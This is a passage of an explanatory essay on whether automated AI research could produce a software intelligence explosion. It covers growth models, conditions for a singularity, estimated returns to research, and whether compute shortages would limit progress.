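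The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes about 76% as long. For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings take, in months:

4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 ≈ 17

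By then software is 512 times better than at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Most of the speed-up comes late. The first four doublings take between 12 and 13 months, compared with 18 at a steady pace, and many people might attribute that difference to a good year. The last five take less than five months, compared with more than 22 at a steady pace.

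Nothing in the equation stops the series at nine. The tenth doubling takes 12 days, the eleventh takes nine, and the sum of the whole infinite series is

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

(0.763 is the 76% given to one more digit.) At 19 months A becomes infinite, which is a mathematical singularity. The exact date depends on what the 4.5 months describes. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also gets 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. But if 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the growth rate on the first day, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, because growth is already speeding up, and A becomes infinite at 16.65 months.

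None of these papers treats the date as a forecast. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited, so the model must fail before it reaches infinity. They add that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the example.

Swapping the two exponents makes the loop fade. Each doubling takes 31% longer than the one before, because λ − β is now −0.39 and r is about 0.72.

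| λ − β | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings | If the series never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months | infinite after 19 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months | never infinite |
| −0.39 | 13 months | 39 months | about 150 months | never infinite |

Even the fading loop never quite stops. Its software keeps improving, but the ninth doubling takes more than three years.

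Two loops with the same r can speed up at different rates, because r determines only whether a loop speeds up or fades. The difference λ − β determines how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would still be about 1.39, but progress would take 12 doublings, or about 23 months, to become ten times faster.

A loop's starting pace is separate from whether it speeds up or fades. The example begins at today's pace, but the arrival of millions of AI researchers might raise the pace at once. A tenfold jump would make every doubling ten times shorter, so the fading loop's first four doublings would take less than three months, compared with 18 months at today's pace. A loop with r below 1 could therefore still cause an intelligence explosion if it started with a large enough jump, though it would fade afterwards.

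The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether a loop is sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a number, like the one that describes a nuclear chain reaction, to compare how strongly an improvement boosts later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements lead to ever larger ones. More money, staff or chips can speed up research without changing this number, and it can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

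### A singularity that came due

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a growth model to 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and work together, so a larger population might grow faster instead of being held back by crowding. In the best-fitting curve, the percentage growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population, so each doubling took about half as long as the one before. This is the equation for automated research with λ − β close to 1. The curve typically came within about 7% of the estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

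Time magazine reported that von Foerster didn't believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to illustrate a problem. Still, in the 1970s and 1980s the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). From about 1993, population fell below the equation's curve as birth rates dropped. For 2020 the equation gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number, and the date for which it predicted an infinite population passed last month.

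*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025), a later analysis, supports the curve more, though over a shorter period. It finds that population grew hyperbolically from about 1700 to 2000, on a path that would have reached infinity in 2030. It then fits a modified formula in which population peaks instead of becoming infinite.

So a model with a singularity can fit centuries of data well and still be badly wrong about what comes next. This one failed long before people ran out of room, because the feedback changed and a larger, richer population stopped producing faster growth. λ and β could change in a similar way, which would produce a growth spurt like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe.

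Chance makes the date even less certain. Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random, but increasingly often as software gets better. Their model is still certain to reach infinity if r is above 1, and never does otherwise. But the date becomes a range that never narrows relative to the time left. If each improvement makes software 10% better, the standard deviation is about 14% of the expected wait, whether that wait is 19 months or 19 days.

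They also calculate how soon somebody could detect the acceleration. Their hypothetical observer sees every improvement, knows how often improvements arrived at the start, and only has to choose between steady growth and the acceleration in the worked example. To keep the risk of error to 5% either way, the observer would need to see about 29 improvements of 10% each, by which time software would already be 16 times better. The trend would be detectable sooner if the improvements were smaller, because there would be more of them to count, but nobody outside a company sees close to a full list.

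### The time each turn takes

In the smooth equations, any rise in A immediately enlarges the workforce looking for the next improvement. In practice, developers have to finish a better system and put it to work before it can help them. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay, the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Ord compares the loop to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. The sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up again, so the volume rises in steps. At 30 metres each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes the result well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

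If every turn of the loop takes the same time, the loop completes a finite number of turns in any period, and each turn adds a finite amount, so A is always finite. This holds however fast the improvements grow, and it also holds if the turns get shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as a week or even a second.

To reach infinity by a certain date, the loop must complete infinitely many turns before it. Ord proves that this kind of growth has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

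- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times, added up without end, come to a finite total.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the improvements, added up without end, pass every limit.

The first condition is named after Zeno's paradox, in which a runner has to cover infinitely many ever shorter stretches of track. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop makes only finitely many turns by any date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many turns.

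Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail the Zeno condition. Suppose successive generations take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, and the next eight. This pattern continues forever, so the total time grows without limit. Generations of 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the condition, because they add up to 2 years.

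Solomonoff's 1985 essay contains an early example of a loop that gets fast enough. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research behind the doublings. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so they finish the next one in a year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and the whole series takes four years. Faster chips shorten the generation time because they speed up the researchers themselves, whereas adding researchers who work at the old speed might not shorten it at all.

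Solomonoff's own, more cautious calculation began when AI had as much research capacity as all human computer scientists, and it included a yearly budget for buying more machines. If the budget could buy a tenth of that capacity each year at the starting price, research capacity became infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally and instead forecast that capacity would grow at least a hundredfold over those years.

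Two of Ord's extreme cases show that a loop with no singularity can grow faster for decades, and be more worrying to live through, than a loop that reaches infinity in a finite time. In the first, the turns take 1 year, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after the first turn, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth turn, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. This loop has no singularity. In the second, the times shrink very slightly faster, with the nth turn taking 1/n^1.01 years, and the turns add only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on to A. This loop does have a singularity, but it comes after about a century, and A gains only about 10 points in the first decade.

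### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth in the worked example is much slower if each generation takes a fixed time. Suppose a generation takes three months, about as long as a big training run, and adds three months of progress at the rate reached when it began. After 18 months, software is 18 times better. In the smooth model, it would be about 1,900 times better by then, and the improvement would become infinite a month later. The stepwise loop takes about 30 months to make software 1,900 times better, and the improvement never becomes infinite.

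That is still extremely fast. By month 30, each turn is making software about five times better, whereas steady doubling every 4.5 months would have improved it by a total of only about a hundredfold. Li and colleagues analyse a continuous model in which every improvement takes a fixed time to add to research labour. They prove that if r is above 1, each such delay eventually multiplies the number of doublings so far by roughly r. With r = 1.4, a loop that had achieved 100 doublings would have about 140 one delay later, and about 196 after another. The number of doublings therefore grows exponentially, which is called double exponential growth.

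In smooth models that use a fixed power of A, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity in a finite time. Other smooth equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, such as one in which the speed of progress is A × log A, but only in a very narrow range. When progress comes in separate generations, the range is wide. Any loop whose improvements grow more than in proportion to A outpaces every exponential, and it stays finite unless its generation time also shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly hit a minimum, so he regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case for explosive loops.

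So rising growth rates alone are not a sign of an approaching infinity. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would still be finite on every future date, though many readers of the economic models would expect a singularity after seeing those first three months.

The letter r means different things in the two approaches. Ord's r is the power of A in the smooth equation, 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 at the same threshold, λ = β, and they are almost identical in the worked example, at 1.390 and 1.386, because β is so close to 1. But with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 2 while Ord's r is 1.25.

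Ord suggests what an explosion would look like if the generation time fell for a while and then stopped falling. AI would first improve exponentially at the pace human researchers set. As AI took over their work and the generations shortened, the growth rate would climb, making growth faster than exponential. Once the generations could get no shorter, growth would settle into a new and much steeper exponential, provided that each generation still improved the software by the same percentage. Eventually growth would level off.

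The minimum time for each round of improvement depends on what is being improved. An agent can redesign its own scaffold (the program that feeds a model its instructions and tools) in seconds, while a better method for training models takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. But Ord expects an agent that only rewrote its own scaffold to run out of useful changes soon, because the model inside would stay the same.

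Burtsev's model leads to a similar speed limit. When research is already very fast, extra researchers do little to make improvements compound faster, because each gain takes effect only in the next system. If the amplification number is 1.4 and the development cycle takes six months, the effect of a small extra improvement takes about a year to double, however large the workforce. Yudkowsky's Chicago reactor was slow for the same reason, since its output could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. A company that wanted a faster explosion would have to shorten its cycle, and Ord suggests that regulators might ask companies to report how long their cycles take.

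### Where the ceiling might be

All of these models also need an upper limit on progress. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because progress will run into the limits of computation and physics, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

In the worked example, progress becomes ten times faster only after software has improved about 370-fold. If the best possible software for existing chips were only 30 times better than today's, improvement would stop before progress became four times faster. Better algorithms made one simple training task 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026. An improvement of a few hundredfold is therefore not absurd, although past gains do not show how much further software can improve.

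Burtsev describes how each step gets harder as software approaches the ceiling on what a given approach to AI can do, with the difficulty rising without limit. The feedback cannot keep up, so the amplification number falls below 1 some way short of the ceiling. A new design for AI systems could raise the ceiling and restart the process. On this view, an explosion might come in bursts, with a pause whenever one approach was exhausted before the next appeared.

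An intelligence explosion would stop at its lowest ceiling. Ord lists several, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data, and intelligence itself. An explosion that exhausted what neural networks can do might stop far below what other designs could achieve, so the resulting AI wouldn't necessarily reason perfectly. Two explosions that began from different systems might even end at different levels.

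### What does A measure?

So far A has stood for "software quality", as if that were a well-defined quantity. Chan and colleagues admit they do not know how to weigh a system that does the same work more cheaply against one that does work no earlier system could do.

The mathematics is best justified when A measures the efficiency of running AI, because E then rises in proportion to A. But existing estimates of r for AI research use the efficiency of training. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips, but nobody knows how many extra researchers the added capability is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce doubles in this case too, but call the assumption potentially questionable.

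Using intelligence itself would be harder still, because it has no agreed unit and, as with chess ratings, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Ord finds that singularities are less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a score rises past every limit by some date, its logarithm does so by the same date.

This agreement fails when one scale has a maximum and the other does not. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. As a machine approaches perfection, that time goes to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right goes to 100%. METR's time horizon is similar in some ways. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in METR's set, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning on the job or coming up with new ideas, and a better AI might do the same tasks with far less computation.

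Burtsev avoids the problem by measuring only how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become at a fixed standard of performance. He calls the result "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence". It can be estimated, but it excludes tasks that no present system can do at any price.

A self-improvement loop depends on how much a rise in A adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their condition by splitting the loop into links, from better algorithms to more capable AI and from more capable AI back to better algorithms, and multiplying the links' strengths. A weak link can stop the acceleration even when the others are strong. In the worked example, the loop speeds up only if each doubling of training efficiency makes the AI workforce at least 65% more productive. Chan and colleagues assume 100%, but if the true figure were 50%, the loop would fade even with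 the same λ and β.

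## Are the returns to AI research high enough?

If research is fully automated, a self-improvement loop speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. Economists measured something close to r in other industries before anyone measured it for AI.

### Chips, crops and drugs

Jones, whose 1995 model supplied the growth equation, wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) with Nicholas Bloom and two other economists. They test the question one industry at a time, dividing the industry's yearly rate of progress by its number of researchers to get what they call research productivity. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage, so money spent on equipment counts as the researchers it could have hired.

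The study measured progress by transistors per chip, crop yields per acre and newly approved drugs, and found that research productivity fell steeply in each case. It is the source of the eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites. That rise only kept chip density doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014. In the American economy as a whole, research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, but productivity growth did not speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) rounds the 4.3% to 4% in its growth model.

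So β is above 0, but r can still be above 1. Research effort on chips grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. In the whole economy, effort doubled every 16 years, while productivity grew at one or two percent a year and took 35 to 70 years to double, which puts r between about a quarter and a half. Research productivity fell in both cases, but a loop would explode with the r for chips and fade with the r for the whole economy.

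But the figure for chips is too high for a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that research spending covers equipment as well as people, whereas this kind of explosion would add researchers while compute stayed roughly the same. The r for extra researchers alone would be lower.

### Three fields of AI

For AI itself, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from an Epoch AI post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). For each field, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth rate of research effort with the rate at which better methods had cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. They used the number of papers in the field as a proxy for effort, although Chan and colleagues describe the proxy as the number of unique authors.

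The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. But the 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten, are wide. They run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

The data behind these figures are poor. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume progress was steady. The separate exponents also look doubtful, because the λ of 1.40 in the worked example is an average of theirs and they regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic. They hope the data constrain the ratio better than they constrain either exponent.

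Ideas also cross between fields. Many language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers. That idea draws heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of language papers misses. If the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, as Ho and Whitfill suspect university research did compared with company research, the true r is higher than the estimate.

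Computer chess offers better data because programs' ratings record their progress year by year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated an r of 0.83 for chess, with a margin of error that extends just above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes from their study that returns to software research may be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

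Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of effort that does not depend on papers. They looked at OpenAI after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, using continuous growth rates, in which 0.69 a year means a doubling. OpenAI's spending on compute grew at about 1.3 and its staff at about 0.85, while the training efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1. Roughly two-thirds of research money goes on compute, so research input as a whole grew at

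(0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15

and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96. If we count only staff, r is 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3. The choice of what to count as effort is enough to move r across the threshold.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case that the returns are high enough in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought. Like the argument from millions of copies, theirs starts with sudden growth in the research workforce, but it adds evidence that progress would keep speeding up afterwards. In several areas of software, quality has improved faster than research effort has grown, which suggests an r between 1 and 4.

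Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles. The company would have a fixed supply of chips for its experiments, and each new model could take months to train. They accept that both would slow progress but think there are plausible ways around them.

The bottom of Eth and Davidson's range is exactly at the threshold, and their evidence for a lasting speed-up has the same weaknesses as Ho and Whitfill's data.

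In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much would happen before progress slowed. Their answer depends on three assumptions: research speeds up by 2 to 32 times on the day AI takes it over, r is 1.2 (with a range from 0.4 to 3.6), and software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. In their model, r falls as software approaches the limit.

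Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. These numbers are partly judgement, since nobody has measured the initial speed-up or knows where the limits are, but they make the claim more definite. On this view, a software intelligence explosion is more likely than not once AI has taken over the research, but it would probably be worth a few years of ordinary progress, far less than the thousandfold leap in intelligence in Bostrom's example.

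### How compute distorts the estimates

AI software improved while companies were multiplying their compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from researchers. If compute supplied two-thirds of the growth in research input and then stopped growing, extra researchers could supply only the remaining third. Under a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, Ho and Whitfill find that we should divide all their estimates by three, which would reduce even the 1.89 for language models to 0.63.

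Compute can also inflate measured software progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. The innovations account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Those that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest together contributed a factor of about 2.6.

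The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a change of this kind. Its gains are large in big training runs and modest in small ones, so its advantage over older designs grew each time companies moved to bigger runs. That growth looks like software progress even in a year when nobody invents anything, but it would stop if compute stopped growing.

An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted curves to data on 231 models and found this effect negligible. Retraining models is the better test because the experimenter can change one thing at a time, although extrapolating to large runs adds some doubt.

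Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Still, the factor of 2.6 is not a forecast of what an automated laboratory would achieve, because a company with today's chips would keep them and already works at a scale where another advance like the transformer would help. Such an advance would be hard to find because, according to Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and check.

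### Gains that the estimates leave out

Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out reinforcement learning and better scaffolds.

A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), tries to include the later stages. It tracks the least training compute that any developer had needed to reach a given capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. That amount fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, compared with the usual estimate of about threefold.

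These are gains in catching up, as the title indicates. A developer that wants to match an existing model can copy the leader's methods and train on the leader's outputs, which a company at the frontier can't do. The post still suggests that threefold a year is a low estimate for the period since 2023, but it doesn't establish that frontier software improves 60-fold a year.

The estimates also assume that enough ordinary researchers can replace a genius. If they can't, the estimates understate the value of gains in capability.

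### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, builds a model to address this last problem. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research output a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

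Suppose efficiency soars while capability stays fixed, with AI able to do 90% of tasks. The AI's share of the work then takes almost no resources, and the human researchers all move to the remaining tenth. Research output has a ceiling, which depends on how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If it can't at all, the ceiling is ten times what the humans could produce alone, as in Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks. With the degree of substitutability that Tadepalli mainly uses, it is about 370 times. Even that higher ceiling is fixed, so progress slows as ideas keep getting harder to find.

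Now suppose capability rises towards 100% while efficiency stays the same, and the company's chips can do the work of, say, 10,000 researchers. As AI learns to do new tasks, this labour is spread over more kinds of work, but the total is still equivalent to 10,000 researchers. A fixed workforce, whether human or AI, cannot keep progress going against diminishing returns.

An explosion therefore needs both. Tadepalli derives a separate r for each, and the lower one determines whether the loop speeds up in the long run. The model never reaches full automation, but the loop can still accelerate if the human share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough.

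For efficiency the calculation is simple. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, and that the research staff of leading AI companies grows at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that the next round needs.

Capability takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks to check progress against. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Software accounts for about 46% of that growth and bigger training runs for the rest. Tadepalli then uses the human completion times in METR's task set to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. At that rate, software progress alone would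 cut the human share by about two-thirds a year. After adjusting for how well one task can substitute for another, Tadepalli gets an r of 3.45.

The conversion is the weakest part. It relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to every task over one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and r for capability drops to about 1.4. The method also assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. The models' failure to design useful tests for METR gives reason to doubt that.

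### How fast is AI getting cheaper to run?

Efficiency is the lower of the two, so the growth rate of 0.92 deserves a closer look. It is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on *The Price of Progress* (2025). That paper shares several authors with Gundlach and colleagues' study and tracks the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, better software cut the cost of a given score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.2 a year.

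That is much slower than the 9-fold to 900-fold yearly price falls behind the argument from millions of copies. The rates differ partly because those price falls include cheaper hardware, and partly because *The Price of Progress* counts the cost of the whole test. Recent models often cost less per token but use many more tokens to reach an answer. At 3.2-fold a year, an automated workforce on fixed chips would take about four years to grow a hundredfold.

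The other three estimates concern training and share the remaining weight equally. They are the 2024 study's figure for language models, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for computer vision (2022), and the small part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that does not depend on scale. Dividing each by the same growth in staff gives very different values of r. The last row adds MIRI's range, which Tadepalli did not use.

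| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that do not depend on scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Computer vision (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Pretraining of language models (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Cost of running open-weight models (*The Price of Progress*) | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Catching up, later training included (MIRI) | 16-fold to 60-fold | 3.2 to 4.8 |

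The estimate of r also depends on the weights. If we drop the estimate in the first row and keep Tadepalli's proportions among the other three, r for efficiency rises from 1.07 to 1.26. Tadepalli's denominator is open to the same objection as Ho and Whitfill's. If the growth of experiment compute counts as research input, r falls to 0.8.

### What the 49% means

To see how much these doubts matter together, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, each time picking the six inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. The r for efficiency fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of runs, and the r for capability between 0.60 and 8.22. In 49% of runs, both were above 1, so the loop exploded. Only the r for capability was above 1 in another 37%, only the r for efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

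This figure is the share of input combinations that pass a test, so it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and calls the data "individually weak and also somewhat cobbled together". For example, the staff figures begin in late 2022, whereas the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

We can also infer little about a run's speed from whether it passes the test. "Explosion" here means self-sustaining acceleration, so a run with an r of 1.01 passes and one with 0.99 doesn't, even though the two would look alike for years. At Tadepalli's central value of 1.07, once the loop had settled into its long-run pattern, total research effort would have to grow about 10¹⁴-fold for progress to become ten times faster. With the r of 1.39 in the earlier worked example, effort would have to grow only a few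 hundredfold. A run that fails the test could still fit years of progress into months if automation brought a big enough jump at the start.

The more reliable result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle. Its r was the lower of the two in 80% of runs, and this comparison doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth exploded, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove about 45% of the uncertainty over whether the loop explodes, more than learning all five other inputs together. More precise time horizons would hardly reduce that uncertainty. METR's November update strengthens the case for capability but doesn't change the case for efficiency, which is the weaker condition.

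The model omits some things that could make an explosion more likely. It does not cover full automation, which would remove the human bottleneck. It also treats AI with better research judgement than any person as only more efficient at that task, although such judgement might open up lines of work that people would never have tried.

The largest omission, by contrast, makes an explosion look more likely. The model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, who need no chips to test their ideas or to train the next system. A shortage of experiment compute could therefore stop the loop in a run that Tadepalli counts as an explosion. Dividing the r for efficiency by three, the correction that Ho and Whitfill apply to their own estimates, would lower it to about 0.36, and even the top of its 95% interval to 0.84. That correction would be too severe if better software also made experiments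 cheaper, or if small experiments could show what works at large scale.

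## Could compute, data or slow work hold progress back?

Experiments use most of the compute that AI companies devote to research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released model. In a software intelligence explosion, millions of automated researchers would have to share a supply of chips that a few thousand people already keep in use. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

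### Substitutes and complements

The objection fails if extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They might, because researchers with more time to think can design better experiments and skip the unpromising ones. But they eventually have to test their ideas, and some tests may need a lot of compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, which means plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, which means it doesn't. When σ is 0, more of one is useless without more of the other.

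Suppose researchers (L) and experiment compute (K) matter equally in some laboratory, and set both to 1. A standard formula then gives its research output:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of K × L, and at σ = 0 into the smaller of the two. If AI multiplies the researchers while K stays at 1, the results are:

| σ | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with 10,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
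|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5, even ten thousand times as many researchers can't double the laboratory's output. The ceiling is lower if compute matters more than labour. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, and with that weight output can't exceed 1.5 times its original level.

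Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the self-improvement loop. If σ is above 1, the loop speeds up when r is above 1, as before. If σ is 1, researchers' contribution is weighted by their share of spending, which is why Ho and Whitfill divide r by three. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, so progress can keep speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

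### Evidence from four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how much labour and compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down buys more compute per employee, and the size of this response gives σ. If compute per employee doubles when the relative price halves, σ is 1, and if it quadruples, σ is 2.

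Some of the data was solid, such as the staff costs in DeepMind's accounts, but much of it was guesswork. The headcounts included people who do no research, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites. To price each company's compute, Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips it was using. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

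They analysed the data in two ways. The simpler analysis treated research as a combination of people and raw compute, and gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much of it per employee. If this estimate is right, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not by itself prevent a software intelligence explosion.

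The frontier version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, because useful experiments may have to grow as the models do. It gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

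The answer reverses because computation got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. As the price of a unit of computation fell steeply relative to wages, companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute, which implies that they were using compute in place of staff. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. If a computation costs a tenth as much as before and a frontier training run needs 1,000 times as many, one full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much. Measured by the price of an experiment, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they have no substitute.

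Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the simpler one, but if it described research correctly, taking the size of training runs into account should have made little difference to the estimate. The simpler version's estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. In most of their checks σ stayed between about 1.5 and 2.8, but a different calculation lowered it to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements. A value so close to 1 would still leave a lot of room for growth. In the imaginary laboratory, 10,000 times as many researchers would produce about 30 times the output.

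The frontier version gave a σ close to zero or negative in every check, but it depends more on the assumed ratio. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes, yet this number is one of the two inputs whose effects the analysis is meant to separate. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments in 2024 also implies a ratio of about nine, not a third. A wrong ratio doesn't distort the result if it was equally wrong every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

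Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They want companies to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Ways round a shortage of chips

Companies already learn a good deal from small experiments. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular curves that show how a model's errors fall as its size, data and compute grow. Chan and colleagues point out that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible. The evidence for this reply is good for predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale, but much weaker for discovering something like the transformer, whose advantage is modest in small runs.

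To lift the ceiling on research, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. A company that could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size could run a thousand times as many with the same compute, but in Whitfill and Wu's model this gain comes only once and the ceiling remains.

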